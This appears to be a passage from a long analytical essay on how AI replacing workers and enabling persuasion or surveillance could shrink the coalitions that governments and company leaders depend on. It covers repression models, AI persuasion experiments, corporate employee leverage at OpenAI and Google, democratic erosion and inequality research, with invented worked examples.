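A more active opposition provokes more repression, which discourages the opposition. Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and m = t/(1 + t²).

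| Technology (t) | Government stops the opposition early | Opposition wins if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Better technology at first puts the government in more danger, but later makes it safer, because people stop trying to organize when they will probably be caught. The turning point depends on the invented costs, but Dragu and Lupu show that repression rises with technology under much more general assumptions.

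Repression rises even when the technology helps only the opposition. Suppose t is 1 and a new messaging app halves the opposition's costs while doing nothing for the government. The government responds by raising r from 50% to 67%, and its chance of falling drops from 25% to 22%. The government is still worse off because it spends more on repression, so it would have preferred to ban the app.

Successful protests are therefore a misleading guide, because studying only the movements that reached the street leaves out the ones the police broke up beforehand. A fall in shootings of protesters might also be a bad sign, if it happens because nobody can organize a protest.

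In the model, though, the government can only choose how much to repress. It can't offer concessions instead, such as building a hospital, and the choice between repression and concessions is the one that matters most in Xu's argument and in selectorate theory.

### Persuasion instead of public goods

A leader could also try to change what people want. A president who needs 40 million votes normally has to offer voters something in return. If AI could persuade people to support her, her winning coalition would be just as large, but she might keep its support despite providing worse roads and dirtier water.

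In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next year, so it wants to be able to change the majority's mind cheaply.

If 70% of people support a policy that the elite wants to drop, the elite has to move opinion by 20 points. If only 55% support it, the elite has to move opinion by 5 points, which costs one sixteenth as much if the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift. The elite therefore does best when the public is split almost evenly. Whenever it influences opinion, it pushes the public toward such a split, and the public gets there sooner when persuasion is cheaper.

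This may be different if two opposed elites take turns in power, because an evenly divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. Each elite may then prefer to build a majority too large for the other to reverse, which could make the public less divided.

The model assumes that elites can buy changes of opinion, and AI has proved persuasive in experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive, mostly because it could supply more information faster. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

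But people in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) tested something closer to everyday use, randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

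The difference matters because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a political argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign that the large effects in studies have carried over to real politics. This is fairly reassuring for a democracy with many competing sources of information. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but it wouldn't protect a president who stopped providing clean water.

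An autocrat can put persuasive AI in schools and compulsory apps and can silence replies, advantages that the chatbot in the experiment didn't have. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Later corrections undid the damage in their study, but an autocrat could ban such corrections.

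A ruler may not need to convince anyone to prevent a protest. In the experiments in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to three weeks, but didn't make anyone more confident. That might be enough for a ruler who only needs people to be too unsure to join one, though it would be of little use to a candidate who needs enthusiastic voters.

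### What frightened people hide

A ruler might avoid mass arrests because they frighten workers and investors and so reduce the revenue from taxing their output, but good surveillance makes mass arrests unnecessary. Xu found that the average county with surveillance cameras detained roughly one more activist every ten years, which has no noticeable effect on the local economy. Revenue from AI, like oil revenue, would largely keep coming in even under harsh repression.

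Governments can punish opponents without imprisoning them. Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and in 2004 it distributed the names through the bureaucracy with a simple computer program. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of those identified as opponents fell by 5%.

Anyone who saw this happen would hesitate to sign the next petition, so the more a ruler punishes people for what they reveal, the less they reveal. Xu thinks governments try to avoid this problem by keeping repression quiet and leaving people unsure who the targets are. By 2017, political detentions in the camera counties had fallen back to about the level elsewhere. This may be because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because people had learned to hide from the cameras, but Xu's data can't show which.

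When people hide their views from a ruler, AI could partly make up for it by monitoring what they do instead of what they say. Faking travel and spending for years is harder than keeping quiet online. But a ruler who wants to fix problems such as empty clinics and corrupt officials also needs to hear about them, and cameras would miss much of what people could report. A ruler whose revenue came from AI would have less use for such complaints, except as a warning of unrest.

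A ruler would still need to know what his commanders were thinking. They know better than most people how the surveillance works, and they have the most to lose by being honest.

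## Whom company leaders depend on

The chief executive of a large company is in much the same position as the general. About a dozen people can remove her, and she can use the company's money to keep them on her side. She also needs employees to do the work and customers to buy the product, although neither group usually has a vote. AI would affect her need for employees first.

### Directors in place of commanders

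Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply selectorate theory to companies in *The Dictator's Handbook*, excerpted in *Holding On To Power* (2024). The selectorate is the shareholders, who may number in the millions. The winning coalition is often no more than 10 to 15 people, mostly directors and senior managers. Coalition members receive private goods such as salaries, fees and stock options. Dividends and a rising share price are the closest to public goods, because they benefit every shareholder.

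These are closer to club goods, because only shareholders get them. When a chief executive raises the share price to please the board, a cashier who owns no shares gets nothing, and may lose her job if layoffs raised the price. So even if the theory is right about companies, a larger coalition mainly protects investors.

The book's main example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1999. The board that chose her had 14 members, three of them relatives of the founders. By 2001 it had 10. She then merged the company with its rival Compaq, despite a shareholder revolt led by two of the founders' sons, and brought five Compaq directors onto a board of 11. In 2004 directors' pay doubled to more than $200,000 a year, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share. The theory predicts roughly this behavior from a leader in trouble.

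The board forced her out anyway in February 2005. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that directors with large shareholdings cared more about the share price than about their fees, and the price had fallen from about $53 to about $20 since her appointment. But both of the founders' sons had left the board by 2002. Technology shares had also crashed in 2000, and INSEAD's *Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016) notes that the price was rising when she lost her job. The theory could have explained her survival just as easily.

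Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004) provide a more systematic test in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, comparing 372 randomly chosen US companies with 91 accused of accounting fraud. They estimated coalition size mainly from the number of directors and officers and how many officers received stock. Among companies not accused of fraud, adding three people to the coalition was associated with a drop in private goods from about 4% to 3% of all benefits. It was also associated with market value growing about 10% faster, though dividends hardly changed.

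Company size might explain part of this, because large companies have more officers and spend a smaller fraction of their value on executive pay. The results also weakened when each company was compared only with itself over time, though that test was limited because the data covered about three years per company.

More surprisingly, companies with larger coalitions were more likely to face accusations of fraud. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders of such companies are easier to remove for bad results and so have more reason to hide those results. Before the alleged frauds, executives at the accused companies received less than the model predicted for companies like theirs, which suggests that they were protecting their jobs more than enriching themselves.

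A board can only punish bad results it knows about, and it often learns of them from employees. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telephone company WorldCom uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting.

### How employees get a say

In some countries, employees have a formal say in who runs their company. At German companies with more than 2,000 workers, they elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers, although the shareholders' side breaks ties. They elect a third of the board at companies with 500 to 2,000 workers and none of it at smaller ones. Unlike citizens, workers lose this vote when they lose their jobs, and a German company that automated its way from 3,000 workers to 400 would have no employee directors left.

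Elsewhere, employees have to rely on quitting, striking, refusing tasks or disclosing what they know. These work better the more it would cost the company to do without them. Suppose 200 engineers threaten to quit over a contract that would bring in $50 million of profit, and losing each engineer would cost the company $500,000 in recruitment and delays. Signing the contract would then cost it $100 million, so it turns the contract down.

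Google gave way to employee protest in 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which was reportedly worth only about $9 million.

OpenAI's employees overruled the board, which had the formal power to remove their chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four directors fired Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back by November 22, with a mostly new board.

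This was a victory for employees, but it did not obviously improve accountability. The directors ran a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and their power to fire the chief executive was one of the main checks on him. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### Two disputes in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group expected another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticized the donation as an attempt to block regulation of AI. In June Brockman told them he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

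Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with the president's retreat. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم, in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), attributes it to fear that talented people would leave for Anthropic. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, top AI researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers on regulation. They may be taking too much credit, since executives also faced a public backlash against AI.

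Staff pressure failed to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher at the company's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes lobbying senior colleagues against it. Google announced the classified contract in April 2026. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October.

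The difference may lie in what each company stood to lose. Brockman was donating his own money, so OpenAI lost nothing when he stopped. Refusing the Pentagon could have started a dispute with the government, and Anthropic had already had one that year. People who resign one at a time, months after the decision, also put less pressure on a company than 700 who threaten to leave together.

Speaking out has risks. On October 1 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi sees as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits. Employees can also ask the government to act where their employer won't. In July about a thousand people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition for regulation, as Washenko (2026) reports in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*.

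### Replacing the pyramid

Drago and Laine expect AI to empty companies from the bottom up, a process they call *pyramid replacement*. They picture a white-collar company as a pyramid with many junior employees and few senior ones:

1. The company hires fewer entry-level staff, because AI does the simplest tasks.
2. It stops hiring them altogether and cuts hiring at the next level.
3. It lays off the most junior staff, perhaps using a recession as the occasion.
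4. AI takes over most middle-level work, and competitors force the company to keep up.
5. Only the top executives remain.
6. The board replaces the executives too.

They admit that the last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions or a need for personal relationships could slow the earlier ones. Hiring of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first stage but doesn't show that the later ones will follow.

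AI companies may be furthest along in automating their own work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 90% of its engineers, who increasingly direct and review the work. If one engineer now oversees what ten used to write, losing that engineer does the company more harm. For a while, automation could give a few people more leverage and everyone else less.

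A company could try to buy the loyalty of those few employees with private goods, as the general does with his commanders. This doesn't always seem to work, since some researchers at OpenAI objected to their company's politics despite being among the best-paid employees in the world. But if AI could direct and review the work too, those few employees would also lose their leverage. In the invented example, if AI cut the cost of losing an engineer from $500,000 to $100,000, the engineers' resignations would cost the company $20 million, so it would sign the $50 million contract.

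Formal rules would then matter more. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the board's decision to fire Altman would probably have stood.

New technology has weakened unions' hold over company leaders before. In January 1986 about 6,000 printers and other workers went on strike at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers. Print unions had long been able to stop a newspaper overnight, but Murdoch had secretly equipped a new plant in Wapping, in east London, where journalists could typeset their own articles by computer. He dismissed the strikers and kept publishing, and the strike collapsed after about a year. It also failed because members of another union helped run the plant and the police kept its gates open.

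Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts, at a time when studios couldn't yet have replaced them with it. Unions may therefore need to bargain over automation before it works well, though even then the prospect of it can weaken them. The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu argue that the threat of automation helps explain why US wages grew slowly when unemployment was low, because employers who could automate a job have less reason to raise its pay. Their evidence comes from a model of the whole economy, so it can't show what happened in any particular negotiation.

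### Owners, courts and customers

None of this changes who can formally remove the chief executive, but at some AI companies that group is already almost as small as it can be. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares, so the other shareholders combined could not outvote him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

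Two other companies deliberately separated control from ownership. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the shares could appoint and remove the company's directors. In 2023, Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and which was designed to choose most of its board. These arrangements could restrain a leader even if AI did all the work, provided the people in charge were willing to use their power. The events at OpenAI in 2023 give reason to doubt that they would be, although a board would have less reason to fear a walkout if the company had hardly any employees.

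Courts can act for shareholders with almost no votes. In 2024 a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion at the carmaker Tesla, in a case brought by a man who owned nine shares. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. Regulators can also fine a company or stop it from releasing a product, though a government that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue might hesitate. Lenders have power over companies that borrow to build data centers, but they mostly use it to make sure they are repaid.

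Rival companies can strengthen or weaken employees' leverage. In both disputes, OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave because they could go to rivals. But competition from rivals could also force a reluctant company to automate, and when no company needs more staff, employees have no leverage in threatening to quit.

Customers can leave too. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed in June 2026 that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, partly over Brockman's donations, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Even if all of them canceled, they would make up less than 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025. A boycott might work better against a company with fewer customers or closer substitutes.

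### Who would buy the goods

If companies replaced their workers, they might run out of customers. People who hope this will restrain companies often mention Henry Ford, who roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914, supposedly so that they could buy his cars. A company can't make money this way, because workers spend only part of their raise on its products. Ford had a better reason to raise pay, because so many workers had quit in 1913 that he had to hire nearly four people for every job that year.

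Companies as a group might still gain if everyone had more to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models whether business owners would protect the middle class for this reason. In the model, people buy necessities first and add luxuries as their income rises. The middle class is made up of the skilled staff that mass production requires. Once AI replaces them, everyone earns the same unskilled wage, and the makers of luxuries lose their market.

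The owners control policy and can tax their own profits to pay everyone a basic income. The number of different goods each person can then buy is

l/((1 − t)c + tk),

where l is the wage, t the tax rate on profits, c the price of each good and k the cost of making it.

Suppose the wage is $120, and each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make (invented numbers). Without a tax, people buy 12 goods each. A 40% tax on profits funds a $30 payment to each person, so they buy 15. The makers of the three extra goods together gain $9 per customer after tax, but the makers of the other 12 lose $24. If owners compete to pay politicians for the policy they want, the makers of necessities win and the tax is zero. A luxury producer who could set policy alone would choose a tax just high enough for people to afford its product.

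Owners could also block AI to preserve the middle class, but in the lobbying version of the model they do this only if they expect high taxes once AI arrives. So companies' need for customers gives some owners a reason to share their wealth, but these may not be the owners with the most influence.

The makers of necessities can take this attitude because people in the model still earn an unskilled wage. If AI took that work too, the wage l would be zero. The basic income comes entirely from profits on what people buy, so they could then buy nothing at any tax rate, and companies would have to find other customers.

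The model leaves out the most obvious customers, the owners, on the assumption that they are too few to matter. That assumption would be poor if owners received most of the economy's income. By one estimate, the highest-earning 10% of American households already accounted for about half of all consumer spending in 2024, although many of these high earners are employees whom AI might also replace.

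Companies can also sell to one another. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, made about 88% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from data center products. The buyers still hope to earn that money back from ordinary people and businesses, but owners who wanted rockets or more computing power for their own purposes could keep such suppliers busy without those customers.

A supermarket chain can't easily switch to making rockets, so its managers would have good reason to lobby for their customers' incomes. Its shareholders might care less if they also owned shares in a rocket company.

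## Elections and responsiveness in established democracies

Citizens of a democracy, unlike most employees and customers of a company, have a vote, and they keep it when they lose their jobs. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument that replacing workers with AI could erode accountability. If AI took half of the country's jobs but elections stayed honest, the president would still need 40 million votes, and many would have to come from people without work.

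Selectorate theory supports the objection, since its model and its tests on oil and aid both suggest that a large coalition protects people even when the government's revenue doesn't depend on their work. Mass unemployment might even make voters harder to ignore, because people who had lost their careers to AI would presumably notice if politicians ignored them. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, cites an argument by Bhatti and Erikson that people on low and middle incomes are a majority, so politicians can ignore them only if they don't notice or don't care enough to vote for someone else.

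### Why a president who loses leaves office

The reply is that election rules last only while someone can enforce them. Leaders would rather depend on fewer people, so a president who has lost an election may be tempted to stay in office. She leaves if she expects others to force her out.

Suppose that staying in office is worth 1 to her. If she leaves, she keeps her freedom and a chance of returning, which together are worth v. If she refuses, other people remove her with probability q, and she then suffers a punishment c, such as prison. She leaves if

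v ≥ (1 − q) − qc, which means q ≥ (1 − v)/(1 + c).

If v is 0.3 and c is 1 (all the numbers here are invented), she leaves as long as the chance of removal is at least 35%. Now suppose strikes and unpaid taxes would bring her down 20% of the time on their own. Judges, officials and soldiers who refused to cooperate would do so 40% of the time in one country and 30% in another. If the two threats are independent, the chance of removal is:

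| | While strikes and unpaid taxes are a threat | After AI makes them harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger institutions | 52% | 40% |
| Weaker institutions | 44% | 30% |

AI takes the same power away from workers in both countries, but only the second country's president stays in office after losing an election. Before AI, nobody could have told the countries apart by their elections, because presidents who lost left office in both.

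Both kinds of enforcement have historical examples. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, German unions called a general strike that about 12 million workers joined, officials refused to work for the coup's leaders, and the coup collapsed within days. Workers' economic power seems to have mattered a great deal there, but very little in South Korea in 2024. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, legislators got into the parliament building and voted it down within hours, and he gave way before unions could organize a strike. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

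### How a democracy's coalition could shrink

A president can reduce the number of votes she needs without canceling elections. If 80 million people vote, she needs just over 40 million votes. If a friendly electoral commission throws out 8 million of her opponent's ballots, she needs just over 36 million. If the commission will announce whatever result she likes, she needs the support of only the commission and whoever protects it.

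Job losses from AI could erode accountability by first weakening unions. Workers who are easy to replace can't strike effectively, so unions would lose members and money. Parties that relied on unions might then turn to a few rich donors. Leaders who owe little to ordinary voters could put loyal people in charge of courts and elections, and nobody would be strong enough to stop them. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a similar process as a feedback loop, in which AI makes incomes less equal, giving elites more influence and making the public angrier. The weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, which grows further.

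The evidence for the early steps is thin. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, checked which of about 3,000 policy proposals governments carried out in 30 European countries over nearly forty years. Proposals that the richest fifth supported were somewhat more likely to become policy than those that the poorest fifth supported. Persson and Sundell found no systematic sign that this gap was wider in countries where few workers belong to unions or where the law doesn't limit campaign money, as it should be if weak unions or rich donors were the reason. Inequality and low turnout didn't explain the gap either.

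This finding counts against the idea that ordinary people lose influence whenever unions shrink. But in all of these countries most households still lived on wages, and a small union can still stop the trains. In France, only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, yet the country is famous for its strikes. The study can't show what would happen if strikes no longer caused any disruption.

In *Reply to Fiscella* (2025), Rau and Stokes argue that from the 1980s parties of the left courted university-educated city dwellers and became less recognizably working-class, while conservative parties continued to oppose social spending. They say this left an opening for ethnonationalist parties, some of which went on to undermine democracy. If they are right, parties can stop representing workers long before those workers lose their jobs.

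### Elected leaders who weaken democracy

The last step, in which leaders take over courts and electoral bodies, has happened. Political scientists call it *democratic erosion* or backsliding. An elected leader harasses the press, weakens the courts and interferes with elections, usually a little at a time.

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country as eroding if experts saw a decline both in the limits that courts and legislatures put on the government and in those that voters, the press and civil society put on it. The decline also had to be caused by the leader's own power grab. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average. The signs they looked for included purges of judges, errors in the voter register and a less independent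 electoral commission. The commission's independence is also part of the newer index of W, so erosion and a shrinking coalition partly overlap by definition.

Inequality was among the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes measured it with the Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. A country as equal as Sweden (26.4) had a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year. The chance was 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States (38.4) and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. By the same formula, a Gini coefficient ten points higher would raise the American figure to about 15%.

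Old democracies were no safer from erosion than young ones, and national wealth gave only weak protection. This is consistent with Boix's finding that no rich democracy had broken down by 2007, because erosion usually stops short of breakdown. Of the 22 countries, only Venezuela had ended up as an autocracy on Rau and Stokes's yes-or-no measure. The rest still held elections that a leader could lose, so their winning coalitions may have shrunk without becoming small.

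Other researchers doubt that inequality causes democratic decline. Ansell and Samuels (2018) find no clear evidence across countries that it damages democracy. Brazil's democracy did not improve when inequality fell there in the 2000s, and Turkey's declined with no apparent change in inequality. They also argue that democracy protects rich people's property better than dictatorship does, so the rich have little reason to undermine it. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* reviews several studies with null or mixed results and criticizes Rau and Stokes for using few controls. Its own comparisons within countries over time gave mixed results, and even the statistically significant effects were tiny.

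Rau and Stokes did also compare each country with itself over time, and inequality still predicted erosion. Some of the disagreement may come from what each side measured. Most of the skeptical studies test whether inequality lowers a country's general democracy score, which also reflects coups and many other things, while Rau and Stokes looked only at power grabs by elected leaders. Their result is still a correlation, and it would be unwise to treat the 15% as a forecast.

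Even if the correlation is causal, it supports a different argument from the one about leverage. In Rau and Stokes's account, unequal societies produce voters who feel left behind, distrust courts and legislatures, and despise the other party. Those voters elect a leader who promises to tear down the system, and they forgive her for doing it. AI could therefore endanger democracy by making incomes less equal, even if leaders depended on their citizens as much as ever. Taxing AI profits and sharing them out might avoid this danger, since the study measured inequality after taxes and benefits, but it would not restore workers' power to strike.

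Leaders who erode democracy don't always neglect the public. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India have favored more generous spending than rival parties on the right. Selectorate theory can explain this if such leaders still need millions of votes, but then the worst effects of a small coalition would come later, if at all.

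### Whose wishes policy follows now

If elected governments already ignored most people, votes wouldn't offer much protection against AI. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens 2012) is the best-known argument that the US government does ignore them. Gilens used opinion polls from 1981 to 2002 to estimate how many poor, middle-income and affluent Americans supported each of 1,779 proposed policies, then checked whether each became law within four years.

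Proposals with more support were more likely to pass, whichever income group the support came from. But the groups mostly wanted the same things, so this didn't show whose support had counted. Among proposals on which two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, support from the affluent still predicted what became law, while support from poor or middle-income people hardly mattered.

Enns argues that this step produced a statistical illusion known as *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example with four proposals:

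| Proposal | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 35% |

The affluent favor A and B more than the poor do, and the reverse is true of C and D. In each pair, the second proposal is more popular with both groups and more likely to pass. But if the chance of passing is plotted against support among the poor for all four, the best-fitting line is flat, as if the opinions of the poor made no difference. The line slopes upward when support among the affluent is used instead. Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data. When he separated the proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did from those they liked less, greater support among the poor went with a greater chance of passing in both sets.

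This weakens the claim that most people have no influence, but it doesn't show that they have an equal share. In the example, A and C have the same average support, yet A, which the affluent prefer, is more likely to pass. Enns found a similar gap in the real data. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns replied that politicians don't know how opinion differs between income groups on each proposal, so something other than attention to the affluent must explain the gap, though he doesn't know what. He also accepts that Gilens's data can't settle whether the government responds to everyone equally.

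Other researchers have found smaller differences. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that the rich and the middle class agree on more than 90% of proposals, and that the rich win only slightly more often when the two disagree, according to a passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Enns also cites a study of 77 issues on which Californians had voted directly. It found that state legislators' votes matched those of their poorest neighborhoods about as well as those of their richest.

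Hardly any of this research is about the very rich. Gilens's affluent group is at the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that. Too few billionaires answer opinion polls for anyone to measure their influence this way.

### What a fall in wages would add

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered criticism from Enns by arguing that ordinary people often get what they want only because richer people want it too. On this view, ordinary people could stop getting what they want if richer people came to want something different.

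AI might end the overlap between what affluent and middle-income families want. The teachers in Bakersfield live on their salaries, as most middle-income families do, so both groups want low unemployment and decent public schools. If AI took the teachers' jobs, they would have even more in common with middle-income families and much less in common with people who lived on income from AI companies. Policy that followed the teachers' wishes would still suit most people, but policy that followed the wishes of AI companies' owners might not, particularly on taxing AI.

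So a fall in wages would probably put far more people on the same side. It might also leave that side with less to spend on politics, since people without wages can't easily pay union dues or donate to candidates. Which effect matters more depends on how much an election is decided by the number of supporters and how much by money. *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* says that most of the gains from two generations of rising inequality in the United States went to the top 1% or even the top 0.01%, whom everyone else could easily have outvoted. One reason it gives for why this didn't happen is that Republicans and many Democrats came to accept a kind of free market capitalism with less support for government benefits. Voters who expected to live on benefits might be harder to persuade of this view.

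To hold governments accountable, workers displaced by AI would also have to vote. In 1982 the political scientist Steven Rosenstone found that Americans in financial trouble, including the unemployed, were less likely to vote, perhaps because they had more urgent problems. But Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that turnout rose where unemployment was high. Losing a job may discourage people from voting, while high unemployment around them may worry others enough to vote.

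### What politicians say about AI and jobs

Fear of losing a job may matter more to politicians than actual job losses. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, argues that jobs could dominate the politics of AI, because people notice when they or their friends are out of work, vote accordingly, and have heard politicians promise jobs all their lives. He thinks parties might act on this before AI has replaced many people. In *AI & Jobs*, he expects US Democrats to run against AI more readily than Republicans. Young office workers in cities, who are the most exposed to AI, lean Democratic, while Republicans are close to technology companies and can point to the construction jobs that data centers bring.

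If that is right, workers may get the most political attention before they lose their jobs. They can still strike, pay union dues and donate, and politicians know that many more people are worried than have been laid off. If 3% of voters have lost a job to AI and 30% fear that they will, a party has a much larger group to win over than those who have already lost jobs.

By spring 2026, politicians seemed to be saying little in parliament about AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to sort the speeches and checked a sample by hand. About 5,300 concerned AI and work. Such speeches became more common, but even in 2026 they made up well under 1% of the total.

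When politicians did discuss AI and work, this is what they proposed:

| Response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI through investment, infrastructure or help for firms | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours | 2.3% |

The largest part of the regulation, more than a third, was about copyright, the media and creative work rather than jobs in general. This probably reflects who was complaining at the time. The low figure for compensation is also unsurprising while overall employment has hardly fallen, and it could change quickly if layoffs spread.

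Parties disagreed mostly about whether AI was a threat at all. Among speeches that took a clear view, radical left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of theirs, while parties of the right called it an opportunity in more than about 80% of theirs. Social democrats described it in each way about equally often but still leaned toward promoting AI. Parties in government were more enthusiastic than parties in opposition. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million jobs within a decade, and later proposed a moratorium on new data centers with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. But Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement has mostly refused to take AI seriously.

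Chueri and Törnberg cite several studies which found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Surprisingly, these parties talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. They may be able to keep these voters by talking about immigration instead. Workers who are worried about automation can thus change the result of an election without getting anyone to do much about the problem.

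Political attention to job losses may not lead parties to protect elections either. A party can appeal to frightened workers by offering retraining or promising to block layoffs. Making it harder to pack the electoral commission with loyalists doesn't help those workers this year, though it might matter more once they have lost the power to strike.

### How much time institutions have

How long workers keep that power depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and it may spread much more slowly than it improves in the laboratory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organizations will take longer to change and that this will set the pace of the transformation. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal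 Technology* (2025). American factories did not get half their power from electric motors until about 1920, almost forty years after the first power stations opened.

Even if AI spread twice as fast as that, several elections would take place while most people still worked. Voters and legislators could use that time to tax AI profits or protect courts and electoral commissions. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform. They accept that slowing change can give people more time to act, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

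However, the same slowness affects the reforms. A country that takes fifteen years to automate its tax office may take as long to rewrite its election law. The average period of erosion in Rau and Stokes's data lasted nine years, so a leader could do a lot of damage before AI had replaced most workers.

A leader could use AI to weaken accountability before it spreads through the whole economy, starting with the few offices that count votes or enforce court orders. Some safeguards in those offices make the work less efficient. For example, requiring officials from two parties to sign off on a count makes counting slower and more expensive. A government seeking efficiency might well replace those officials with software, which would save money in honest elections but remove a check on a leader who wanted to falsify the count.

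## Whether great wealth would make up for lost leverage

Even if AI leaves leaders dependent on very few people, everyone else might still live well, because AI could also make the country many times richer. A leader who shares a small part of an enormous income may give people more than they now get from a leader who shares nearly all of a modest one.

### How much richer the country would have to be

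In the worked example, a leader with half a million essential supporters spends 99.3% of revenue on public goods, while one with a thousand spends 8%. These shares don't depend on the amount of revenue, so the leader with a thousand supporters would need about 12 times as much revenue to match the other's spending on public goods.

The table repeats the calculation for other coalition sizes. It also shows how long the growth would take at 3% a year and at 30%, a rate far higher than any large economy has sustained.

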